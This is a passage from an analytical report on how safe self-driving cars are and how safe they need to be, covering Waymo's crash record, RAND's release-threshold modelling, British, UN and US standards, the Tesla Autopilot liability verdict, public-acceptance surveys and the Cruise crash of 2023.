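The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV travelling at about 35 mph hit a man crossing the road and threw him about 30 feet into the path of a Waymo car. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo car had detected him stepping into the road and had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph when he struck its left rear side. The man died in hospital, and police said nobody was at fault. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* adds that he was outside a crosswalk.

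So a Waymo car did not start any of the three crashes. Two others could be added to the list. In July 2026 a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian and then a Waymo car, and a woman was in critical condition afterwards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In November a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries. Police were still investigating when Wong reported the crash in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026).

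Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's record so far was nothing to celebrate. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. By that measure, Waymo does worse than the average driver.

However, the two figures count deaths differently. The national figure counts each death once, while Raifman's figure for Waymo includes any death in a crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused the crash. To count human drivers the same way, we have to count a fatal crash between two cars once for each driver. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles,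 compared with two for Waymo's cars.

The right benchmark also reduces the distance needed to show an improvement:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

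By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles in its five main areas, with two known fatal crashes. Average human drivers would have been in about six over the same distance. A car no safer than they are would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is also rough, because the human rate comes from earlier years and includes roads that are faster and deadlier than those Waymo mostly uses.

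Others started all three crashes, which is further evidence in Waymo's favour. If average drivers start half of the fatal crashes they are in, they would have started about three over 271 million miles. A car as dangerous as they are would have had about a 5% chance of starting none. But a single fatal mistake by a Waymo car would weaken this evidence considerably.

Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. It points instead to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation helps to explain why deaths might be rare, but the company ran it on its own software, and reconstructing old crashes can't reveal kinds of mistakes that people don't make.

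We can therefore be fairly confident that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on similar streets. They probably kill fewer as well, but they haven't driven enough miles for us to tell how many fewer.

### Cars that still need a driver

None of these figures measures the safety of a car that needs a human to supervise it or take over. Teoh and colleagues left 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes out of their rate because they happened under supervision, and Waymo doesn't publish its supervised mileage. Even if it did, the supervisors were mostly trained test drivers, whose miss rate may be very different from an ordinary owner's. A Level 2 or Level 3 car would still have to be tested with the drivers who will use it, even if its maker cited Waymo's safety record.

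## Whether beating the average driver is enough

A self-driving car that crashes less often than the average driver may still be too dangerous to allow. That depends on whom it hurts, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and what people would lose by waiting for a better one.

### The argument and RAND's numbers

People who would allow such a car usually argue as follows:

1. The aim is to have fewer deaths and injuries on the road.
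2. A car that is somewhat safer than the average driver brings fewer of both.
3. While people wait for a better car, others die in ordinary ones.
4. Automated cars improve faster when more people use them.
5. Regulators should therefore allow the car as soon as it beats the average driver.

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of its 500 scenarios, early release saved more lives in the short term. Waiting did not save more lives in the long term in any scenario, and the results ranged from about as many deaths as early release to over half a million more.

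RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer than people | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

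"Nearly perfect" here means about one-tenth of the human death rate, a much looser definition than one-hundredth.

With early release, the cars become 90% safer only five years sooner, but people start buying them 20 years sooner, so much of the benefit must come from the earlier purchases. By a rough calculation from the 36,640 US road deaths in 2025, cars that are 10% safer and cover 2% of miles would prevent about 73 deaths a year (0.02 × 0.10 × 36,640), while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles would prevent about 26,400. Early release therefore saves few lives at first, but it can save many more if it brings forward the time when much safer cars cover most miles.

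*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model in which users set how the safety of ordinary cars changes over time, so a user could enter a decline in human skill. But a decline caused by automation should apply only to the future with automated cars. Applying it to the future without them as well would make that future look too dangerous and overstate the safety benefit of automated cars.

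None of the listed inputs represents a human driver who serves as a backup. A user could enter one crash rate for the car and driver together, but would have to work out separately how that rate changes as a more reliable car makes its driver less watchful. It would be wrong to assume that the rate improves steadily for a car like the hypothetical Car B. The RAND results therefore apply to cars that drive themselves, and give little support to selling cars that need supervision.

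When the study came out, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and he had earlier worked on Google's driverless car. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the study.

### Recent advocates and the comparison with medicine

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices (GHSA), welcomed the IIHS study of Waymo in July 2026. He said the standard must be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags, and complained that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting more than 36,000 deaths a year from human driving (GHSA, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often*, 2026). But that standard is much easier to defend for a car with 68% fewer crashes than for one with 10% fewer.

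In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who argued in the New York Times that the results for driverless cars created a public health duty to expand their use quickly. The surgeon compared this to medical trials, which researchers stop early if a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. Schneier found the argument compelling.

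He said the same of an opposing argument by a co-author of a forthcoming book on automated driving. The co-author thought regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the trials of automated cars, and added that a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse deaths by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway.

That is a poor description of drug trials. Patients in cancer trials often die, and what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. Still, patients agree to take part in a trial, whereas a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi hasn't agreed to take part in anything. The surgeon's comparison is also limited, because researchers who stop a trial early have evidence for one drug, not for every drug of its type. Similarly, Waymo's record is a reason to expand its service, but not to admit a competitor that doesn't publish its mileage.

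### Fewer deaths, but different people

Suppose that 100 people a year die in a city's traffic crashes, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. After automated cars replace human drivers, 60 people a year die in vehicles and 30 on foot. Total deaths fall by 10%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half.

Philip Koopman, who questioned the comparisons of Waymo with human drivers, doesn't think lower total harm is enough to make a self-driving car safe. He thinks its maker must also avoid shifting risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people, and the car must not drive in ways that would be negligent in a human driver.

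Defenders of the average-driver standard can reply that the shift is hypothetical. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian crashes suggests that its cars have made pedestrians safer. Regulators could also keep the comparison but check each group separately. That is the right remedy, though it requires data from more miles of driving, since the three cyclist crashes in the IIHS study are too few to judge by.

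A lower crash rate may not reduce total crashes if people travel further. If a car is 10% safer per mile, 11% more driving cancels the benefit. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars. Extra driving is a serious objection to a car that is only slightly safer, but at a 68% reduction in the crash rate, people would have to drive more than three times as far to cancel the benefit.

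The same article argues that cities should invest in public transport, since drivers die at ten times the rate of people who use it. By that figure, a self-driving car that reduced the death rate of human driving by two-thirds would still be about three times as dangerous as public transport. Such cars would therefore reduce deaths when they replaced human-driven car trips but increase them when they replaced bus trips.

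### A careful driver and a slightly safer car

Now suppose a company offers a driverless car that is 10% safer than average to someone who is already 30% safer than average. With the human benchmark of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, the numbers are:

| | Crashes per million miles | Years per crash at 12,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4.06 | 21 |
| The car | 3.65 | 23 |
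| The careful driver | 2.84 | 29 |

The careful driver would have 29% more crashes after switching to the car. That is about one extra crash per driver every 100 years, or about 9,700 more crashes a year if a million such drivers switched.

A driver who is 30% more dangerous than average would gain twice as much as the careful driver loses. If equal numbers of each switched, crashes would fall by 10%. Crashes would rise only if more than two-thirds of those who switched were careful drivers.

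A self-driving car slightly safer than the average driver could make the roads more dangerous if it first replaces driving that was already safer. People who buy new cars are not average. The Swiss Re comparison implied that the newest cars have about 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. If their owners switched to a self-driving car with 10% fewer claims than average, their injury claims would rise by about 12%.

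Careful drivers can keep driving themselves, and they benefit when worse drivers switch to self-driving cars. But people can't easily tell which kind of driver they are. At 12,000 miles a year, an average driver has about a 61% chance of going ten years without a police-reported crash, and the careful driver has about a 71% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a driver is safer than the car. The careful driver's advantage may also shrink after years of letting the car drive.

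In 2017, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers. They also argued that once the cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do, the law should forbid manual driving, because a person at the wheel would be like a drunk robot. They didn't extend this argument to cars that rely on human supervision, because they expected those cars to be dangerous in ordinary use.

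If the car is 10% safer than the average driver, such a ban would put careful drivers into a car that endangers others more than a careful driver does. The case for a ban is stronger if the car is also safer than careful drivers. A car 68% safer than average would have 1.3 crashes per million miles, less than half the careful driver's rate.

### Crashes that an attentive person would avoid

In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and a driverless Cruise car then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. An attentive person would probably have realised she was under the car. This mistake counts the same in an average crash rate as a crash nobody could have prevented.

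Negligence law judges a driver's conduct in the particular case, regardless of the driver's overall record. Someone who runs a red light after 30 years without a crash can't avoid liability by citing that record. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed applying the same test to automated cars. Under their proposal, a manufacturer would be liable when its car drives in a way that would be negligent for a human, however good the car's average record is.

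The reply is that a victim is no better off being hit by a drunk driver than by a car with a software error. If a car prevents many familiar crashes and causes a few strange ones, banning it would lead to more deaths. This is a good argument against a ban, but not against liability, since a company can compensate the people its car injures and keep operating.

Strange mistakes also matter as warnings. If a driverless car drives past a stopped school bus, every car with the same software may do so in the same situation, whereas one person's mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to repeat it. Regulators therefore have reason to act before the crash rate changes. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi company Avride after crashes that raised doubts about how its cars changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and obstacles, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety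 at Midyear* (2026).

### What waiting costs and what early use teaches

Delaying a self-driving car leads to more deaths only if the car would have saved lives, so the number depends on how safe the car is and who would use it. That number may be small at first. If a 10% safer car would cover 2% of miles, delaying it a year for more thorough testing would lead to about 73 more deaths, as long as adoption then catches up. If the delay also pushes back every later stage of adoption, the number would be much higher.

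The claim that use speeds up improvement is plausible, because more driving exposes a car to more rare situations. But Waymo achieved its 68% reduction with a limited fleet of taxis, without first selling millions of cars that were slightly safer than the average driver. We don't know whether faster expansion would have improved its software sooner. Its record shows that a company can far exceed a 10% reduction before most people rely on its cars.

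Early release could also slow progress. Kalra warned that a backlash against a crash could halt the whole industry, even if the car involved was relatively safe, and thought the right threshold was probably "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent accept that releasing slightly safer cars seems sensible if the aim is to save the most lives, but argue that the remaining crashes could make people overreact and refuse to use the cars.

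By the earlier rough figures, a backlash that delayed every stage by one year would lead to about 26,400 more deaths once the cars were in wide use. A fairly small risk of such a delay could therefore outweigh the lives saved in the first years. It is unclear from past cases how large that risk is. General Motors closed Cruise after the 2023 crash, but Waymo continued to expand.

The choice of threshold now matters most for Waymo's competitors. Waymo's cars are well past the 10% threshold, and their reduction of about 80% in injury crashes would satisfy even the 75% policy if that policy were based on injuries. Kalra and Groves counted deaths, for which the evidence is still limited.

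### What British law asks for

The Automated Vehicles Act became law in Britain on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer with the cars than without them. "Careful and competent" is also the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

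The government set out draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed on 9 September. It regards careful and competent as a higher standard than average. Britain's law reform bodies had earlier considered three options:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault
- safer overall than the average driver

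Everyone who responded to those bodies wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. The government chose "careful and competent" as the minimum. It decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one, companies would face demands beyond the international rules, and the safety benefits would be delayed. The last reason is close to Kalra and Groves's argument, though the government sets a stricter threshold than they do.

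The draft sets no target for crash rates. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce enough data, and ministers need to decide before a car has a crash record. They would instead look at how it behaves, including whether it obeys traffic laws, anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. The government expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to improve road safety overall.

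That expectation may be wrong. A car that causes a crash every 50,000 miles could pass many driving tests in a row, yet it would cause 20 crashes per million miles, about five times the human benchmark. The Act partly addresses this by requiring ministers to report each year on how the cars perform in use.

The draft also gives some protection to people whom an average could overlook, by saying that a self-driving car should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. But it doesn't cover the handover from the car to a person, which the government plans to deal with in other rules, so a car could satisfy these principles even if its handovers were risky.

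### The UN rules and US practice

The UN rules have the same basic standard as the British ones but no single numerical threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said at a March meeting that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This lets regulators consider rare dangers that a fixed test would miss, but they have to judge evidence that comes largely from the manufacturer.

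The UN forum approved two versions in June 2026 because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. The version for countries in the 1958 treaty, provisionally called Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

The US voted for the other version, but it has no force in American law unless NHTSA writes its own rules. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries in that treaty are expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the text, but may give notice that they can't.

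The US currently has no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. Its standards mostly concern equipment. In June, for example, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that people will never drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance as others, but NHTSA treated whether they brake at the right moment as a separate question.

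A company that wants to charge for rides in a car without the usual controls needs an exemption. To grant one, NHTSA must generally find that the car would be at least as safe as one that meets the equipment standards, according to Covington. This test compares two vehicles, not a computer and a human driver.

NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated cars in June. Companies had suggested that few would join, and safety groups had wanted something more comprehensive. The government is now working on requirements for how automated cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules, describes repeatable tests of driving behaviour and ways to track safety results, but it doesn't specify how good the results must be.

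Congress may act first. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to produce a safety case showing that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, according to BillTrack50's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill in February.

| | Required standard of driving | Compared with the average driver | Status |
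|---|---|---|---|
| UK | At least careful and competent, with safer roads overall | Higher | Act passed in 2024, consultation on draft principles closed in September 2026 |
| UN | At least competent and careful, with no unreasonable risk | Higher | Approved in June 2026, Regulation 185 open to objections until January 2027 |
| US federal | None yet | No comparison | Rules planned |

The British and UN standards are stricter in spirit than the 10% policy, but neither includes a number to show by how much. Neither requires near-perfection, and neither applies to partial automation (Level 2). In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to write safety rules for Level 2 systems, after investigating two fatal crashes in which it blamed drivers for relying too heavily on such systems. By June, NHTSA had not responded.

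### Who answers for a crash under supervision

A safety standard determines which cars may use the road, but not who should pay when one of them kills somebody. The company can't blame a driverless car's passenger for failing to brake, but if the car is only partially automated, the company has told the driver to supervise and can argue that the driver alone is responsible.

A Miami jury rejected this argument in August 2025, in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

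The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jurors concluded that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot helped make McGee's inattention possible, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

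Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that it shouldn't be held responsible for a distracted driver. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported the company, objecting to the size of the punitive damages and to any legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber's page listed the appeal as pending in August.

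The jury's division of blame seems reasonable in principle. McGee chose to look for his phone in a moving car, and he knew he was supposed to be driving. But a company that sells a system for people to supervise can expect some of them to stop watching, because reliable automation is known to make people complacent. If the company could have reduced that danger at reasonable cost, it should bear some responsibility even if it told drivers to pay attention. A low average crash rate wouldn't be enough to clear the company, because the jury had to decide what contributed to this crash.

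The business groups reasonably worry that companies can't easily predict which extra features a jury will expect. Very large awards could also discourage companies from offering assistance that prevents crashes. These concerns support limiting punitive damages more than they support placing all the blame on the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. On the figures above, that limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million and leave Tesla's share of the blame at 33%.

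## What failure rate the public will tolerate

People may ride in self-driving cars that fall short of the safety they ask for in surveys. Ridership shows what some of them do in practice.

### Asking people how many deaths they would accept

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports the best-known survey. From the answers of 499 people in China, Liu, Yang and Xu concluded that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Liu and colleagues explained in a later paper that interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so the sample wasn't representative.

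Nobody had to say how many times safer a self-driving car should be. The researchers randomly assigned each person to judge either human-driven or self-driving cars, then presented a series of death rates from 1 in 1,000 people a year down to 1 in 10 million. People could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve for each kind of car:

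**share who accept = a − b × log(death rate)**

Reading the curve backwards gives the death rate that a chosen share of people would accept. Half of the respondents accepted about 1 death a year per 480,000 people from human drivers, but only 1 per 2 million from self-driving cars, which is 4.2 times stricter. The researchers repeated this for shares from 30% to 80% and averaged the results. Liu and colleagues later ran the survey with 549 people in South Korea:

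| Type of harm | China: times safer | South Korea: times safer |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

These ratios are sensitive to small differences in opinion. Suppose that acceptance falls by 15 percentage points each time the death rate rises tenfold, and that at any given rate, acceptance is 10 points lower for self-driving cars than for human-driven ones. The method then gives a ratio of 10^(10/15), or about 4.6. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that people find very small numbers hard to judge.

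The answers about human drivers are a better reason for caution. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept human driving only if it killed about one-ninetieth as many people as it actually did. In South Korea the figure was about one-eighth. People in both countries still use cars because they want the benefits, so these stated limits do not predict behaviour. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the public would not accept self-driving cars unless they were four to five times as safe, but such a survey cannot show that.

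The same answers can even support a demand for near-perfection. Compared with the actual death rate, half of the respondents wanted self-driving cars to be about 38 times safer in South Korea and 376 times safer in China. Liu, Yang and Xu called a risk about a hundred times lower than today's "broadly acceptable", and ASIS's *Risks of the New Ride* likens that level to the risk of rail and air travel. The figure of four to five times safer comes from comparing self-driving cars with the human driving people say they would accept, which is far safer than the driving they now tolerate.

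In a follow-up, researchers asked 120 young South Koreans about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk as acceptable as another group had found the risk of an ordinary taxi. But the researchers didn't ask about a taxi that was two or three times as safe, which might have satisfied people too.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

Careful drivers have good reason to want a self-driving car that is more than slightly safer than the average driver, but too many people consider themselves careful for all of them to be right. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed US drivers online and found that most thought they drove more safely than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would buy it, feel reasonably safe riding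 in it, or allow it on public roads. Self-interest explains the condition for public roads less well, since self-driving cars would also replace people who drive worse than they do.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 896 Americans to rank their own safety as drivers. Half claimed to be safer than at least 76% of the country's drivers. At most half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver. Most can still be right to think themselves safer than average, because a small number of very dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate above most people's.

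In another of their surveys, with 1,745 Americans, only 11% of those asked about self-driving cars would ride in one that had 10% fewer crashes than the average driver. The median respondent thought crashes would fall by 66% if everybody drove as they did. The better people thought they drove, the safer they wanted the car to be. Bonnefon writes in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that the few who rated themselves only 10% better than average were content with a car that was 10% better. People who rated themselves 70% to 95% better than average wanted the car to eliminate around 90% of crashes.

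That pattern suggests that people with a more realistic view of their own driving would demand less safety. Shariff and colleagues tested this by telling about half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those who were told ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They also demanded less of a human driver, but their demands of a self-driving car did not change significantly. People's belief that they drive better than others therefore may not cause much of the demand. Some of the link in the earlier surveys could come from how people use a slider, since someone who gives one high number may well give another.

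### Dread, loss of control and blame

People also hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than they hold human drivers. In the same experiment, participants on average wanted a human ride-hailing driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. They would have been passengers either way, so not driving can't explain the gap, although a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down.

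Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each with the average safety record of human drivers. On a scale of 1 to 10, students reported more dread of the self-driving car (6.3 against 4.0), trusted it less (5.4 against 6.4) and found its risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4). In the statistical analysis, lower trust accounted for the lower acceptance, but dread did not. The same was true of 273 South Korean students, although dread did help to explain why they were less willing to ride in the self-driving car. Someone could therefore think the cars safe enough to allow and still be too frightened to ride in one.

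Low trust may also mean the students didn't believe the car was as safe as the researchers said. If so, people ask for part of the extra safety margin in case safety claims are exaggerated, and good independent evidence could reduce that part.

The evidence on control is less direct. Shariff and colleagues cite reviews showing that people trust an algorithm less when they have less control over its decisions, but their own experiments didn't vary how much control a passenger had. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that 33% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about lack of control with partial automation, compared with 47% who were concerned about malfunctions.

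Findings on blame are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people judged a crash involving a self-driving car more serious and less acceptable than an equivalent crash involving an ordinary car. They also cite a study by Awad and colleagues in which people blamed the driver more than the automated car when both had made mistakes. Perhaps people blame the machine most when there is no driver to blame. If so, a company whose cars rely on a human to take over might face less public anger than one with driverless cars, even if its own cars crash more often.

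People may react especially badly when something sold as protection hurts them. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted almost twice the chance of a bad result to avoid being harmed by the vaccine. Carmakers that advertise safety could provoke the same reaction, though nobody in these experiments was judging a car.

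### Most people are wary, but ridership has grown

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% somewhat comfortable, and only 7% extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), from the market research company JD Power, combines several questions into a confidence index, which stood at 39 out of 100 in April 2026, the same as in 2024. High trust in a self-driving car was more common for picking up food (54%) than for transporting children (31%).

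In a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier, and about 60% were afraid to ride in one (Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). Trust had been at 15% in 2022. The survey included only 888 people and had a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, according to Kelley Blue Book, so the changes may be mostly noise.

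The AAA Foundation's surveys cover more people and show a clearer trend. Between 2019 and 2025, US drivers came to trust partial automation more and driverless cars less, even though the evidence of safety is much better for Waymo's driverless cars. For some people no failure rate would be low enough. In a 2018 survey described by ASIS, 38% of Americans said they would refuse to ride in a self-driving car whatever its safety rating.

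Waymo's service has grown quickly. It gave about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 by late March 2026 (FutureSearch). In November, the company still described the weekly total as "over half a million". In California it gave 1.53 million rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, though the gain since spring was modest (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then it operated in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

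The polls and the ridership figures are compatible. The 7% of US adults who would be very comfortable are roughly 18 million people. If each took one ride a month, they would take more than 4 million rides a week, about eight times what Waymo provides. A robotaxi company can therefore keep growing for years even if most of the public does not want to use it.

People who have ridden in a self-driving car are much more positive. In the Pew survey, 40% of them would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. JD Power (2024) found that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident about riding in a self-driving car, compared with 34% of people who lived in cities with robotaxis but hadn't used one, and 20% of the general population. A ride probably reassures people, but those who were already confident are more likely to try one. Researchers would have to offer free rides to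 randomly chosen people and question them before and after to separate these two effects.

Pew's group of riders may also include people who had never been in a driverless car. The 5% who said they had would be about 13 million adults, but Waymo gave roughly 14 million rides in the ten months before the survey, many of them presumably to regular customers. Some respondents may have counted a trip in a Tesla that somebody was supervising.

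Ridership is poor evidence of the failure rate people tolerate, because riders can't judge that rate from their own trips. Someone who takes two average Waymo rides a week in California covers about 440 miles a year. At the company's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that person would be in an injury crash about once every 3,400 years. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, it would be once every 340 years, and the rides would seem just as safe. Most people learn about the failures from the news, so their reaction to a publicised crash may be better evidence of what they tolerate.

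### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Individual crashes have changed public opinion before. According to figures that Shariff and colleagues cite, the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla. By 2025 it had fallen back to about 60%.

Cruise lost goodwill and also faced new limits from regulators. In August 2023, California allowed the company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. Within days, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had it halve its fleet there after a collision with a fire engine.

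On the night of 2 October, a woman was crossing a street in the city against the signal when a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The human driver fled.

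Cruise's early public statements described the other driver and its own car's braking, but left out the dragging. The DMV said that at a meeting the next day, Cruise showed officials video only up to the first stop. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm also criticised the company's "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

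On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's findings that its crash reports were incomplete. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

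The crash and its concealment both seem to have contributed to Cruise's collapse. The company kept its permits for three weeks, while officials lacked a full account of the crash, which is some evidence that the concealment mattered. But the DMV also objected to the car itself, with good reason, since other Cruise cars could have made the same mistake. Full disclosure might have led to a shorter suspension, but it probably wouldn't have prevented one.

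### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day and soon published its account.

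NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at that hour. Waymo's comparison doesn't show whether it was, because a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph to begin with. The NTSB also opened an inquiry. Waymo kept operating, and in August California's regulators approved a large expansion of its service area. JD Power's index, measured about three months after the collision, was no lower than in 2024.

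Waymo's more open response probably helped, but the crashes differed in other ways. The child in Santa Monica was much less badly hurt, the car did nothing bizarre after the impact, and Waymo had a long safety record. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered, but they suggest that a company can injure a child and keep its permission to operate, at least when the injury is minor and an ordinary driver might have done no better.

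Waymo has survived other failures since. As it expanded, its cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The company also took its cars off motorways for more than two months and began gradually returning them at the end of July. Hubbard notes that rides in California dipped in July and August but reached a record in September.

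### Whether people think about losing skill

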